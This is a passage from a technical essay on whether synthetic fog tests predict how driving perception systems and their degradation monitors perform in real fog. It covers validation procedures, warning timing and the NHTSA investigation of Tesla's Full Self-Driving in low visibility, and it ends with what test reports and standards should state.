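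The check on general ability uses the same scores. The models' accuracy on the clean versions of the synthetic videos correlates at 0.89 with their accuracy in real fog, about the same as the 0.87 for synthetic fog. Testing with synthetic fog therefore predicted the models' ranking in real fog no better than testing on clean videos.

He and colleagues point out that the real videos show different scenes and come with different questions, so weather alone may not explain the reversals. Chance is a less likely explanation because both reversals appeared in all four conditions. Still, the real fog set has only 300 questions, so each score has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points.

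### The same detector in synthetic and real fog

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* found that training a detector on synthetic fog improved its performance on synthetic fog but not on real fog. The study trained one copy of the detector on clear images and a second on synthetic fog with 150 metres' visibility. The second copy did better on synthetic fog, scoring 31.9 mAP at that visibility. On real fog from the Seeing Through Fog recordings, it scored 6.3 and the clear-trained copy scored 6.5. A third copy, trained on a mixture of fog densities, matched the second on synthetic fog but scored only 5.9 on real fog.

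The ranking claim fails here, since training on fog brought a gain that existed only in synthetic fog. The fall from 31.9 to 6.3 is harder to interpret because the training images come from Waymo's cars in the United States and the real foggy images come from a different camera in northern Europe. A detector trained on about 800 of the real foggy images reached 25.5 on others from the same collection, but it had adapted to the camera, the roads and the fog all at once. To separate these effects, the tester would need clear-weather images from the same camera and roads. If the Waymo-trained detector also scores about 6 on those images, fog is not the main problem.

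In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC, a Swiss one. Accuracy fell by up to 62.9% at night. The new country and camera must account for some of that loss, though the researchers attribute it to the environment alone. ACDC includes clear views of the same places, which would make a fairer baseline.

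Software that removes fog from images shows a similar split. *From Filters to VLMs* (2025) evaluated such methods by how well detection and segmentation worked on the cleaned images. Classical methods helped in synthetic fog but failed in real fog, which the paper attributes to uneven fog and complex lighting. Generative models trained on neither dataset helped about equally in both kinds of fog.

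Results for lidar in snow are more encouraging. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors trained on its simulated weather performed about as well as detectors trained on real recordings. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), adding simulated snow to real snow recordings improved a detector more than adding clear-weather recordings did, for every class of object. Both papers concern training, though, and simulated snow that is useful for training a detector can still produce a wrong estimate of how often the detector will fail.

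Realistic appearance is not enough either. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, kept its synthetic rain and snow within the range of real photographs on selected measures of appearance. The paper states that this comparison does not test whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

### Evidence about warnings

Few studies compare models' warnings in synthetic and real weather, and those that measure warnings at all suggest that the quality of the warnings does not follow accuracy. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested two segmentation models in increasing amounts of synthetic fog and rain. Both models became less accurate, but the quality of their uncertainty estimates hardly changed in fog and improved in rain. In one image, both models misclassified a bus. The less accurate model reported high uncertainty,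 but the model that was more accurate overall was confident in its mistake and so failed silently.

Mahin and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration in real weather and found that the YOLO detectors had the smallest calibration errors. But the calibration measure does not count missed vehicles.

Becker and colleagues came closest to testing whether warnings that work on synthetic images also work in real conditions. Their monitor recognised real dense fog much less reliably than artificial damage. A tester who had relied on the artificial images would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor recognises real fog, although the effect on silent failures is still unknown.

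### Fog combined with darkness, wet roads and glare

A degradation curve varies one condition and keeps the rest constant. Real fog often comes with darkness, a wet road or glare from oncoming headlights, so critics can fairly object that no single axis describes such a scene.

Synthetic weather can miss these combinations even when it looks convincing. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had vision-language models judge whether pictures showed realistic weather. The models accepted 92.5% of clear-day pictures with snow added by either of two image editors, and 91.7% of real snow photographs. But in the features that neural networks extract from pictures, the edited ones were farther from real bad-weather photographs than other real photographs were. The paper explains that clear-day scenes differ in structure from scenes in real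 bad weather. Adding snow to a clear-day picture leaves those differences in place, including differences in who is on the street.

The tester can measure combinations of conditions directly. Suppose a detector misses 10% of vans in daytime fog and 10% on clear nights. If the two effects were independent, it would miss 19% on foggy nights. A measured rate of 40% would mean that fog and darkness make each other's effects worse, so the tester can't calculate the combined rate from the separate curves.

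Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes expensive, since five visibilities, three light levels and a wet or dry road already make 30. It makes sense to start with combinations that are common or that could cause failures for known physical reasons, such as the fog with oncoming headlights in which a camera failed in Cerema's chamber. The objection still applies to every untested combination.

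### Unfamiliar objects, new places and new cameras

Many shifts, such as a kangaroo appearing or a move from Munich to Mumbai, have no physical scale, and improving the curve won't change that.

These shifts need separate tests, with the results reported separately. For places, the tester can keep whole cities out of the training data and report the results city by city. For a new camera, the tester can repeat the test in clear air and at two or three visibilities to check whether the old curve still applies. Unfamiliar objects are the hardest case, because a tester can only collect examples and report how many the system missed without a warning. Results at 50 and 100 metres' visibility allow a fairly good estimate of performance at 75 metres, but results for 50 kinds of object are little help in predicting how the system will handle another kind.

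### Learning the simulator instead of the weather

Training on synthetic data can make a model's curve look too good. He and colleagues produced a clear example when they trained a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on their synthetic videos:

| Version of the model | Accuracy on synthetic videos | Accuracy on real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 76.7% |
| Two passes through the data, high learning rate | 87.4% | 75.0% |
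| Two passes through the data, low learning rate | 87.3% | 81.8% |

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. The synthetic test did not distinguish between the two trained versions, although in real conditions one performed worse than the original and the other improved by 5 points.

Leakage can also be unintentional. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that training pictures collected from the web already contain common ImageNet-C distortions such as blur and compression. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model has seen the distortions before. The paper introduces six new distortions that web collections are unlikely to contain. Tests based on a physical scale can't avoid leakage by inventing new distortions, because they have to use the condition being tested, such as fog.

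Besides switching to a different fog program, the tester can report results separately for disturbances that were used in training and those that weren't. *RESBev* (2026), which presents a method for making camera-based maps more robust, trains with five kinds of disturbance, including fog and brightness, and reports separate results for those and for five others, including snow, darkness and noise.

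Monitors need a further check, because one that has learned to recognise traces of the fog software would work very well in the synthetic test but give no warnings on the road. The tester can run clear pictures through the software with the visibility set to 10 kilometres. An object 50 metres away then keeps 98.5% of its contrast, so the fog is practically invisible. If the monitor warns much more often on these pictures than on the untouched ones, it is reacting to the processing.

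### Different traffic in bad weather

Adding synthetic fog to a clear-day image leaves the traffic unchanged. On a real foggy road, there may be fewer people, and drivers slow down and turn on their lights. Real fog photographs may also come from different kinds of road than the clear-day ones. In the ACDC images that Mahin and colleagues used, the foggy pictures average 0.5 people and 0.8 trucks each, while the night pictures average 1.7 people and 0.05 trucks. Differences like these change a detector's average score even if the weather doesn't affect the detector.

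Separate curves for each class and distance solve most of this problem. Suppose that, at a certain visibility, a detector finds 95% of vans within 40 metres and 60% of those farther away. If half the vans in the synthetic test are near, the detector finds 77.5% overall. If 80% of the vans on the foggy road are near, it finds 88%. The totals differ by more than 10 points even though the synthetic test gives the correct detection rate for each distance group.

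A van with its rear fog lamp on may be easier to detect than the same van in a clear-day recording with added fog, so the tester should note which vehicles have their lights on and compare them separately. Drivers may also behave in ways that the clear recordings never show, such as stopping on the hard shoulder to wait for the fog to lift. Adjusting the averages can't account for those scenes, and only road data from real fog can show how the system handles them.

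### A validation procedure

The following procedure tests the level, breakdown and warning claims for one system. To test a ranking, the tester would repeat the procedure with each model on the same recordings.

1. Fix the versions of the perception model, the monitor and every threshold.
2. Write down what the curves predict for each band of visibility and distance: the share of vehicles missed, the share of errors with a warning, the false alarm rate and the silent failure rate. Give the document to someone outside the team before collecting any road data.
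3. For each prediction, state the range of road results that would be close enough. Name the few comparisons that will decide the outcome, because with 20 comparisons at the 95% level, about one will fail by chance.
4. Drive the test roads in clear air first. If the system already does worse than predicted there, the cause is the place, the camera or the traffic, and the fog results will not be interpretable until someone has dealt with it.
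5. Record in fog with a visibility meter on the road, and use lidar returns from objects at known distances to find frames in which the fog is uneven. Note the light, the state of the road and, for lidar, the droplet sizes.
6. Label the vehicles without looking at the system's output, using a clear view of the scene or measured positions where possible.
7. Compare the errors with their prediction, and then the warnings with theirs.

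Public datasets are too small or too loosely measured for most of these checks. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a well-known set of real fog photographs, has 101 images. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) used 442 real samples from a collection in which visibility ranges from 20 to 100 metres. The invented detector with a midpoint of 60 metres would find 1% of vans at 20 metres' visibility and 89% at 100 metres, so an average over the whole range could not confirm any point on its curve.

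The visibility readings have to be accurate too, especially where the curve is steep. If the meter reads 75 metres when the true visibility is 67.5, that detector will find 62% of the vans instead of the predicted 71%, even though the curve is right. Stating the acceptable range in metres is therefore better on the steep part. For example, the tester might reject the breakdown claim if the midpoint on the road falls outside 50 to 72 metres. Checking this requires fog with visibility both above and below 60 metres, so a winter of light mist would leave the claim untested.

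The prediction holds if the whole 95% interval for the road result lies inside the acceptable range, and it fails if the whole interval lies outside. If the interval crosses a limit, the tester needs more data. If the tester checked only whether the road result differs significantly from the prediction, a wrong prediction would be more likely to pass with a smaller sample. For example, if the detector finds 50 of 60 vans, the interval runs from 72% to 91%. That is compatible with a prediction of 89%, but also with a detector that misses more than a quarter of the vans. To confirm 89% to within 5 points, the tester would need about 150 independent vans, even if the road result were exactly 89%.

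Suppose the tester records 400 independent vans in real fog with 100 metres' visibility, where the invented system from the warning test had its worst silent failure rate. The system misses 62 of the vans and warns of 10 of those misses. It also gives 30 false alarms.

| Measure at 100 m visibility | Predicted | Acceptable | On the road (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 15% | 10–20% | 15.5% (12–19%) | Holds |
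| False alarm rate | 10% | 5–15% | 9% (6–12%) | Holds |
| Share of errors with a warning | 40% | 30–50% | 16% (9–27%) | Fails |
| Silent failure rate | 9% | 6–12% | 13% (10–16%) | More data needed |

At this visibility, the tester can use the error curve but not the warning curve, because when the model is wrong in real fog, the monitor triggers much less often than the curve predicts. The predicted silent failure rate depends on the warning curve, so the tester should not use that prediction either, even though comparing it directly with the real rate was inconclusive. A tester who had checked only the errors would have approved all the curves.

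The developers may then find the cause, perhaps that the synthetic images lack camera noise, and calculate a new curve that fits the road data. The tester will need new recordings to check this curve, because the developers used the first set to choose the correction.

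## Setting a pass mark and judging a deployed vehicle

Once tests on real roads have confirmed the curves, the tester can judge the vehicle itself. So far, a warning has counted if it accompanied a wrong output, but a driver also needs enough time to act on it.

### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped van. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop. A driver who takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, look up and brake covers another 90 metres first. For a speed v, a takeover time T and a braking rate a, the distance needed is

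$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The warning must therefore come at least 165 metres before the van. If the system detects the hazard only at 60 metres, the car hits the van 2 seconds later, before this driver has touched the brake. If the car braked by itself at 60 metres, it would still hit the van at about 13 metres per second.

The distance depends heavily on the road and the driver:

| Speed, road and takeover time | Before braking | While braking | Total |
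|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, dry road, 3 seconds | 60 m | 33 m | 93 m |
| 30 m/s, dry road, 3 seconds | 90 m | 75 m | 165 m |
| 30 m/s, wet road (braking at 4 m/s²), 3 seconds | 90 m | 113 m | 203 m |
| 30 m/s, wet road, 5 seconds | 150 m | 113 m | 263 m |

A tester should base the calculation on a driver who reacts slowly, because a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for about half of drivers.

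Fog itself has to trigger the warning. At a visibility of 100 metres, a van 165 metres away keeps less than 1% of its contrast, so a camera has almost no chance of detecting it in time. If the van is standing 300 metres inside a fog bank, the system has 4.5 seconds after entering the fog to recognise the fog and alert the driver. If the van is only 100 metres inside, the warning has to come 65 metres before the car reaches the fog.

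The car can also slow down. If it reliably finds vans at 60 metres and starts braking half a second later, it can stop in time from 24 metres per second. If it depends on a driver who needs 3 seconds to start braking, the limit is about 14 metres per second, or 52 km/h.

A warning that comes too late should count as no warning in the test results. In the invented test with 1,000 frames at 100 metres' visibility, the system warned of 60 of its 150 errors, so its silent failure rate was 9%. If 25 of those warnings came with less than the required distance left, counting them as silent failures would raise the rate to 11.5%.

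### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented case involving cars already on the road concerns late warnings. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, and it perceives the road only through cameras. US rules require makers to report certain crashes involving such systems. In October 2024, four of these reports led the regulator, NHTSA, to open a preliminary evaluation, described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In each crash, a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

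The investigation has since narrowed. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the alleged defect was a failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the alleged defect was a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. That system is a monitor in the sense used here. Tesla developed it when the company began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

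NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, by which time it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many drivers received a late alert and how many received none.

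Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, since an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla did not make it for the other six. The share of silent failures that the update catches can't be estimated from these nine cases, because they are all crashes. They leave out every drive in which the old monitor worked and every false alarm that the new one might add. A fair comparison would run both versions on the same recordings and count timely warnings and false alarms for each.

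In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about the monitor both as Tesla first deployed it and after the update. The agency did not know at that point which cars had the update. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA will examine six more incidents that may be related.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported. The agency has asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but not for the mileage in fog or glare, so even complete answers would not give a crash rate for poor visibility.

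### Times and distances in the July 2026 letter

The letter that NHTSA sent Tesla on 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, and some of them ask for much the same data as a test for silent failures. Request 7 covers the time a warning takes. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, Tesla has to state:

- the time from when the obscuring condition first comes into view until the system recognises it
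- the time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from first detection until any alert to the driver
- the time from the alert until the system disengages
- any braking, slowing or steering at or before that point.

Tesla also has to list the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

The distance formula includes these times. Suppose the system takes 2 seconds to recognise the fog and another half second to alert the driver, who takes 3 seconds to start braking. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 165 metres before it starts braking and needs 240 metres in total to stop. If the monitor waits for several suspicious frames to avoid false alarms, the car covers part of that distance during the wait.

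Request 8 asks Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. For conditions that vary in severity, Tesla has to give a physical measure such as visibility range or fog density. With enough levels of severity, the answers would form a degradation curve. But the request asks for the maximum detection distance, so Tesla could truthfully report 200 metres for a detector that found a car at that distance once and usually misses cars beyond 80 metres. The distance at which the detector finds 90% of cars would be more useful.

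NHTSA also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each warning, and for counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor. Those counts match the four outcomes in a silent-failure test only if a "positive" means a wrong output, not just a foggy picture. Another request covers what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

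In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency wants to know why. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away can miss the alert. A change like this can turn failures with a warning into silent ones even though the perception model stays the same, so a test report that covers only the model would not show it.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

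Tesla's main position is that FSD is a driver-assistance system and the driver remains responsible. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. Tesla also says this in its owner's manuals and its briefings to NHTSA, according to Krisher (2024), in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can*.

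The argument has some force in fog, because an attentive driver can see the fog too, but the driver can't see how well the cameras are working. A low sun may blind a camera while the driver, behind a sun visor, still sees clearly and has no reason to suspect a problem unless the car gives a warning. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions were limiting FSD, or that they had to intervene.

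Public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, make that misunderstanding more likely. The letter quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk saying that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether such statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. Such broad claims also make the system harder to judge, because they don't specify how poor visibility must be before the car should hand control to the driver.

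Musk has defended using cameras alone. He told the editor of the electric-car site Electrek that vision with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. He said ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal, so the car was safer without it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports the exchange and objects that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Noisy radar can cause false braking, so Musk's argument is reasonable for clear weather, but it may not hold in fog, which barely affects radar. Settling the question would require testing both designs in the same fog.

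The letter also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek expects the document to show that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss. But Electrek has not seen it, and the title alone is not evidence that Tesla knew this.

Tesla also says that a camera improvement it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if that is true, it would not restore the contrast lost in fog or dust.

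Tesla's answers to requests 7 and 8 were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight other requests, including those about the crashes and the "Radar Saves Us" document. The public may never see the figures, since Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of an earlier response confidential permanently (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024), and NHTSA has said that no public version of a later answer is available (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025).

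A court ruling may open up some of the Tesla safety records that the *Washington Post* sought under FOIA. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge accepted that crash narratives and version numbers were confidential, but found the agency had not shown that releasing data on the operational design domain would do harm.

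An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends' October 2026 overview, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, reports no step in the visibility case after the March upgrade. The agency has not established a defect, and its documents still call it "alleged".

### A fixed limit at each visibility

None of the investigation documents specifies how often a system may fail without a warning. The simplest pass mark is a maximum silent failure rate at every visibility in the operational design domain, together with a maximum false alarm rate. If these limits are 2% and 10%, the invented system passes only in clear air, where its silent failure rate is 1%. Its rate is 9% at 100 metres' visibility and 5% at 50 metres.

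The maker might respond by declaring the car unfit for fog with visibility below 200 metres. The system then no longer has to find vans reliably when visibility is 100 metres, but it has to detect that it has left its domain and warn in every frame. The invented system would still fail, because it warns in only 145 of 1,000 frames at that visibility. It does much better at 50 metres, where it warns in 850 of 1,000.

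A pass mark should apply to whole approaches to a hazard, since one missed frame rarely matters. The tester can count an approach as safe if the car detects the hazard in time to stop or warns the driver with enough distance left to react, and as a silent failure otherwise.

The pass mark has to come from a judgement about harm. If each car in a fleet of 100,000 meets a stopped vehicle in moderate fog once in ten years, the fleet has 10,000 such encounters a year. A silent failure rate of 9% per approach would leave 900 drivers a year without a timely warning, and choosing a limit of 2% means accepting up to 200. The number of crashes would be lower than these figures, because many of the drivers would see the vehicle themselves and brake.

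The pass mark also has to allow for sampling error. To show with 95% confidence that its silent-failure rate is below 2%, a system needs 149 independent approaches without a silent failure. A system with a true rate of 1% would pass this test only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures can give the same confidence and pass more of the good systems. The tester has to fix the number of approaches and permitted failures in advance so that a maker can't keep testing until a lucky run produces a pass.

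### Comparison with people

A fixed limit can seem unfair in fog so dense that nobody could see the van. An alternative is to compare the system with people. There are at least three ways to do this, and they can give different results.

The easiest way to compare the system with people is to show them the same pictures that the perception model receives. They should be able to answer "can't tell", which counts as a warning. Suppose that, at 100 metres' visibility, viewers find 92% of the vans, answer "can't tell" for 6% and wrongly report an empty lane for 2%. The invented system finds 85%, warns of 6% and fails silently on 9%. The viewers and the system warn equally often, but the system fails silently more than four times as often. For a fair comparison, the tester should also include pictures without a van and count how often the viewers and the system report one or give a warning.

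Unlike drivers, people viewing pictures on a screen cannot see movement or lean to one side to avoid glare. However, they know that they are taking a test and may look more carefully than a tired driver would. The comparison measures how much information the pictures contain, so it is better at showing avoidable errors than whether the car is as safe as a person.

Another way is to compare the car with a model of a good driver. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping does this for vehicles that cut in ahead. Its reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to react, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 30 metres per second, this driver would need about 94 metres to stop, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force. The supervising driver in the first example needed 165 metres, mostly because the reference driver is already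 watching the road and the supervising driver was not. A maker that timed its alerts for the reference driver would give them far too late for someone who had been relying on the system.

The third way is to compare crash rates. Tesla has repeatedly told investors and the public that FSD is far safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading in a June letter that cites a Reuters investigation. Even a sound comparison over all journeys would reveal little about driving in fog, because most driving is in good visibility. It would also measure the driver and FSD together, so it could not separate the effect of the system's warnings from that of the driver's own corrections.

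Musk's case for cameras also rests on a comparison with humans. He argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. This suggests cameras could be enough for driving, but it does not show that a particular car sees as well as a person in fog. The ability in question is recognizing when visibility is too poor and slowing down, which people can do.

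A human reference must therefore be paired with an absolute limit. If viewers fail silently on 8% of vans at 50 metres' visibility and the system fails silently on 5%, the system does better than the viewers but would still fail a 2% limit. The car should then slow down or refuse to drive, as a careful person would.

### Weighting by how often each condition occurs

A maker may object that moderate fog is rare, so a poor result there should count for little. It can weight each silent failure rate by the share of driving in that condition. Suppose, again with invented figures, that clear air makes up 97% of driving, fog with 100 metres' visibility 2.5% and fog with 50 metres' visibility 0.5%:

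$$0.97 \times 1\% + 0.025 \times 9\% + 0.005 \times 5\% \approx 1.2\%$$

The average is well below a 2% limit, even though the rate at 100 metres is 9%. If that rate rose to 40%, the average would still be just under 2%.

The average also depends on where people drive. The same car averages 2.8% for a driver in a foggy valley who spends 20% of the time at 100 metres' visibility and 5% at 50 metres, so a national figure would be of little use to that driver.

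Weighting by frequency alone also treats all silent failures as equally dangerous. In clear air, an attentive driver can usually see the van from far away and brake. In fog, the driver may see it too late. Suppose drivers fail to correct 1% of silent failures in clear air and 30% in fog:

| Condition | Share of driving | Silent failure rate | Not corrected by the driver | Uncorrected failures per million cases |
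|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 97% | 1% | 1% | 97 |
| 100 m visibility | 2.5% | 9% | 30% | 675 |
| 50 m visibility | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 75 |

Fog makes up 3% of the driving in this example but almost 90% of the uncorrected failures. The correction rates are guesses, and a real estimate would need studies of drivers in fog. But the rates would have to be very different before fog stopped mattering.

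Weighted rates are useful for estimating harm across a fleet and deciding which problem to fix first. They are a poor basis for approving a car, because good performance in sunshine can offset bad performance in fog. It is safer to require a pass at each visibility level in the domain and a timely warning outside it. The weighted rate can then show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What the standards require

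Existing standards support much of this procedure but leave the maker to set the pass mark. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is not good enough, as when a camera system misses a van in fog. It calls for the maker to identify conditions that can trigger these hazards, set acceptance criteria, test against them and keep watching for problems after release. It mentions several principles for choosing the criteria, including that the overall risk should be lower than without the system. But it sets no maximum for silent failures and no visibility at which a car must warn.

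UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems. The maker must declare the system's limits, and the system must detect when it reaches them, inform the driver and hand over in a controllable way. The regulation does not specify how many metres of visibility a system must cope with, or in what share of cases it may fail to detect that it has reached a limit.

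Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, comes closer to giving a number. It covers cars that drive themselves on certain roads until they ask the driver to take over. The required forward detection range grows with the maximum speed, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 110 metres at 110 km/h. These distances are shorter than the 165 metres above because they are based on the car braking by itself. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts slowing to a stop.

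The regulation allows for weather in which a car can't achieve the required range. The system has to detect conditions that reduce its range and respond, for example by slowing down or returning control. The maker describes the strategy for doing this and an approval authority assesses it, but the regulation sets no limit on how often the system may fail to recognise fog.

The UN has also written rules for all kinds of automated driving systems, and its vehicle-regulation forum scheduled them for adoption in June 2026. The rules rely on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and require the system to recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for. They let the maker and the assessor decide the evidence and thresholds for fog.

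The European Union's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles mention an indicative overall level of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To support that figure statistically, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death. The target applies to a whole fleet, which could meet it even if its cars gave poor warnings in rare conditions.

The United States does not use the UN approval system, and cars there do not have to pass a fog test before sale. Its regulator can investigate a car after sale and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. Europe checks systems before sale, but it can still approve one that is under investigation in the United States. Digital Trends reports that the Dutch regulator gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026, a month after the US investigation moved to its second stage, and that an EU-wide vote is due in December at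 the earliest. China's first mandatory standard for more highly automated cars, which takes effect in July 2027, will add confirmatory tests by outside organisations.

### What a test report must state

Without a common number, buyers and regulators depend on what the maker discloses. A useful test report states:

1. **The system:** the versions of the perception model, the monitor and the driver alerts, every threshold, and the type and position of each sensor.
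2. **The declared domain:** the lowest visibility in metres, with the permitted speeds, light and road conditions. "Light fog" is not enough.
3. **The recipient of the warning:** who or what receives it, in what form, and the least distance or time at which it still counts. The report should give the assumed takeover time and braking rate.
4. **The definition of an error:** which objects count, at what distances, how accurate their positions must be, and whether a case is a frame or a whole approach.
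5. **The source of the data:** how the tester produced or measured the fog, the definition of visibility, the extinction coefficient, and the droplet sizes if the car uses lidar. It should also say whether the developers trained on fog from the same program.
6. **The size of the test:** the number of independent scenes as well as frames, and how the tester chose and labelled them.
7. **The results at every visibility:** the error rate, the share of errors missed by the warning, the false alarm rate and the silent failure rate, each with a 95% interval and separate figures for near and far objects.
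8. **The timing:** how long the system takes to recognise the condition and alert the recipient, including the slowest cases, and how much distance remains at that moment.
9. **The check on real roads:** the predictions made beforehand, the measured results and every prediction that failed.
10. **The pass mark:** the limit at each visibility, who chose it, when and why. If the report gives a weighted average, it should list the weights and their source beside the unweighted rates.
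11. **The untested conditions:** combinations such as fog at night, unfamiliar objects, new places, and any software update released since the test.
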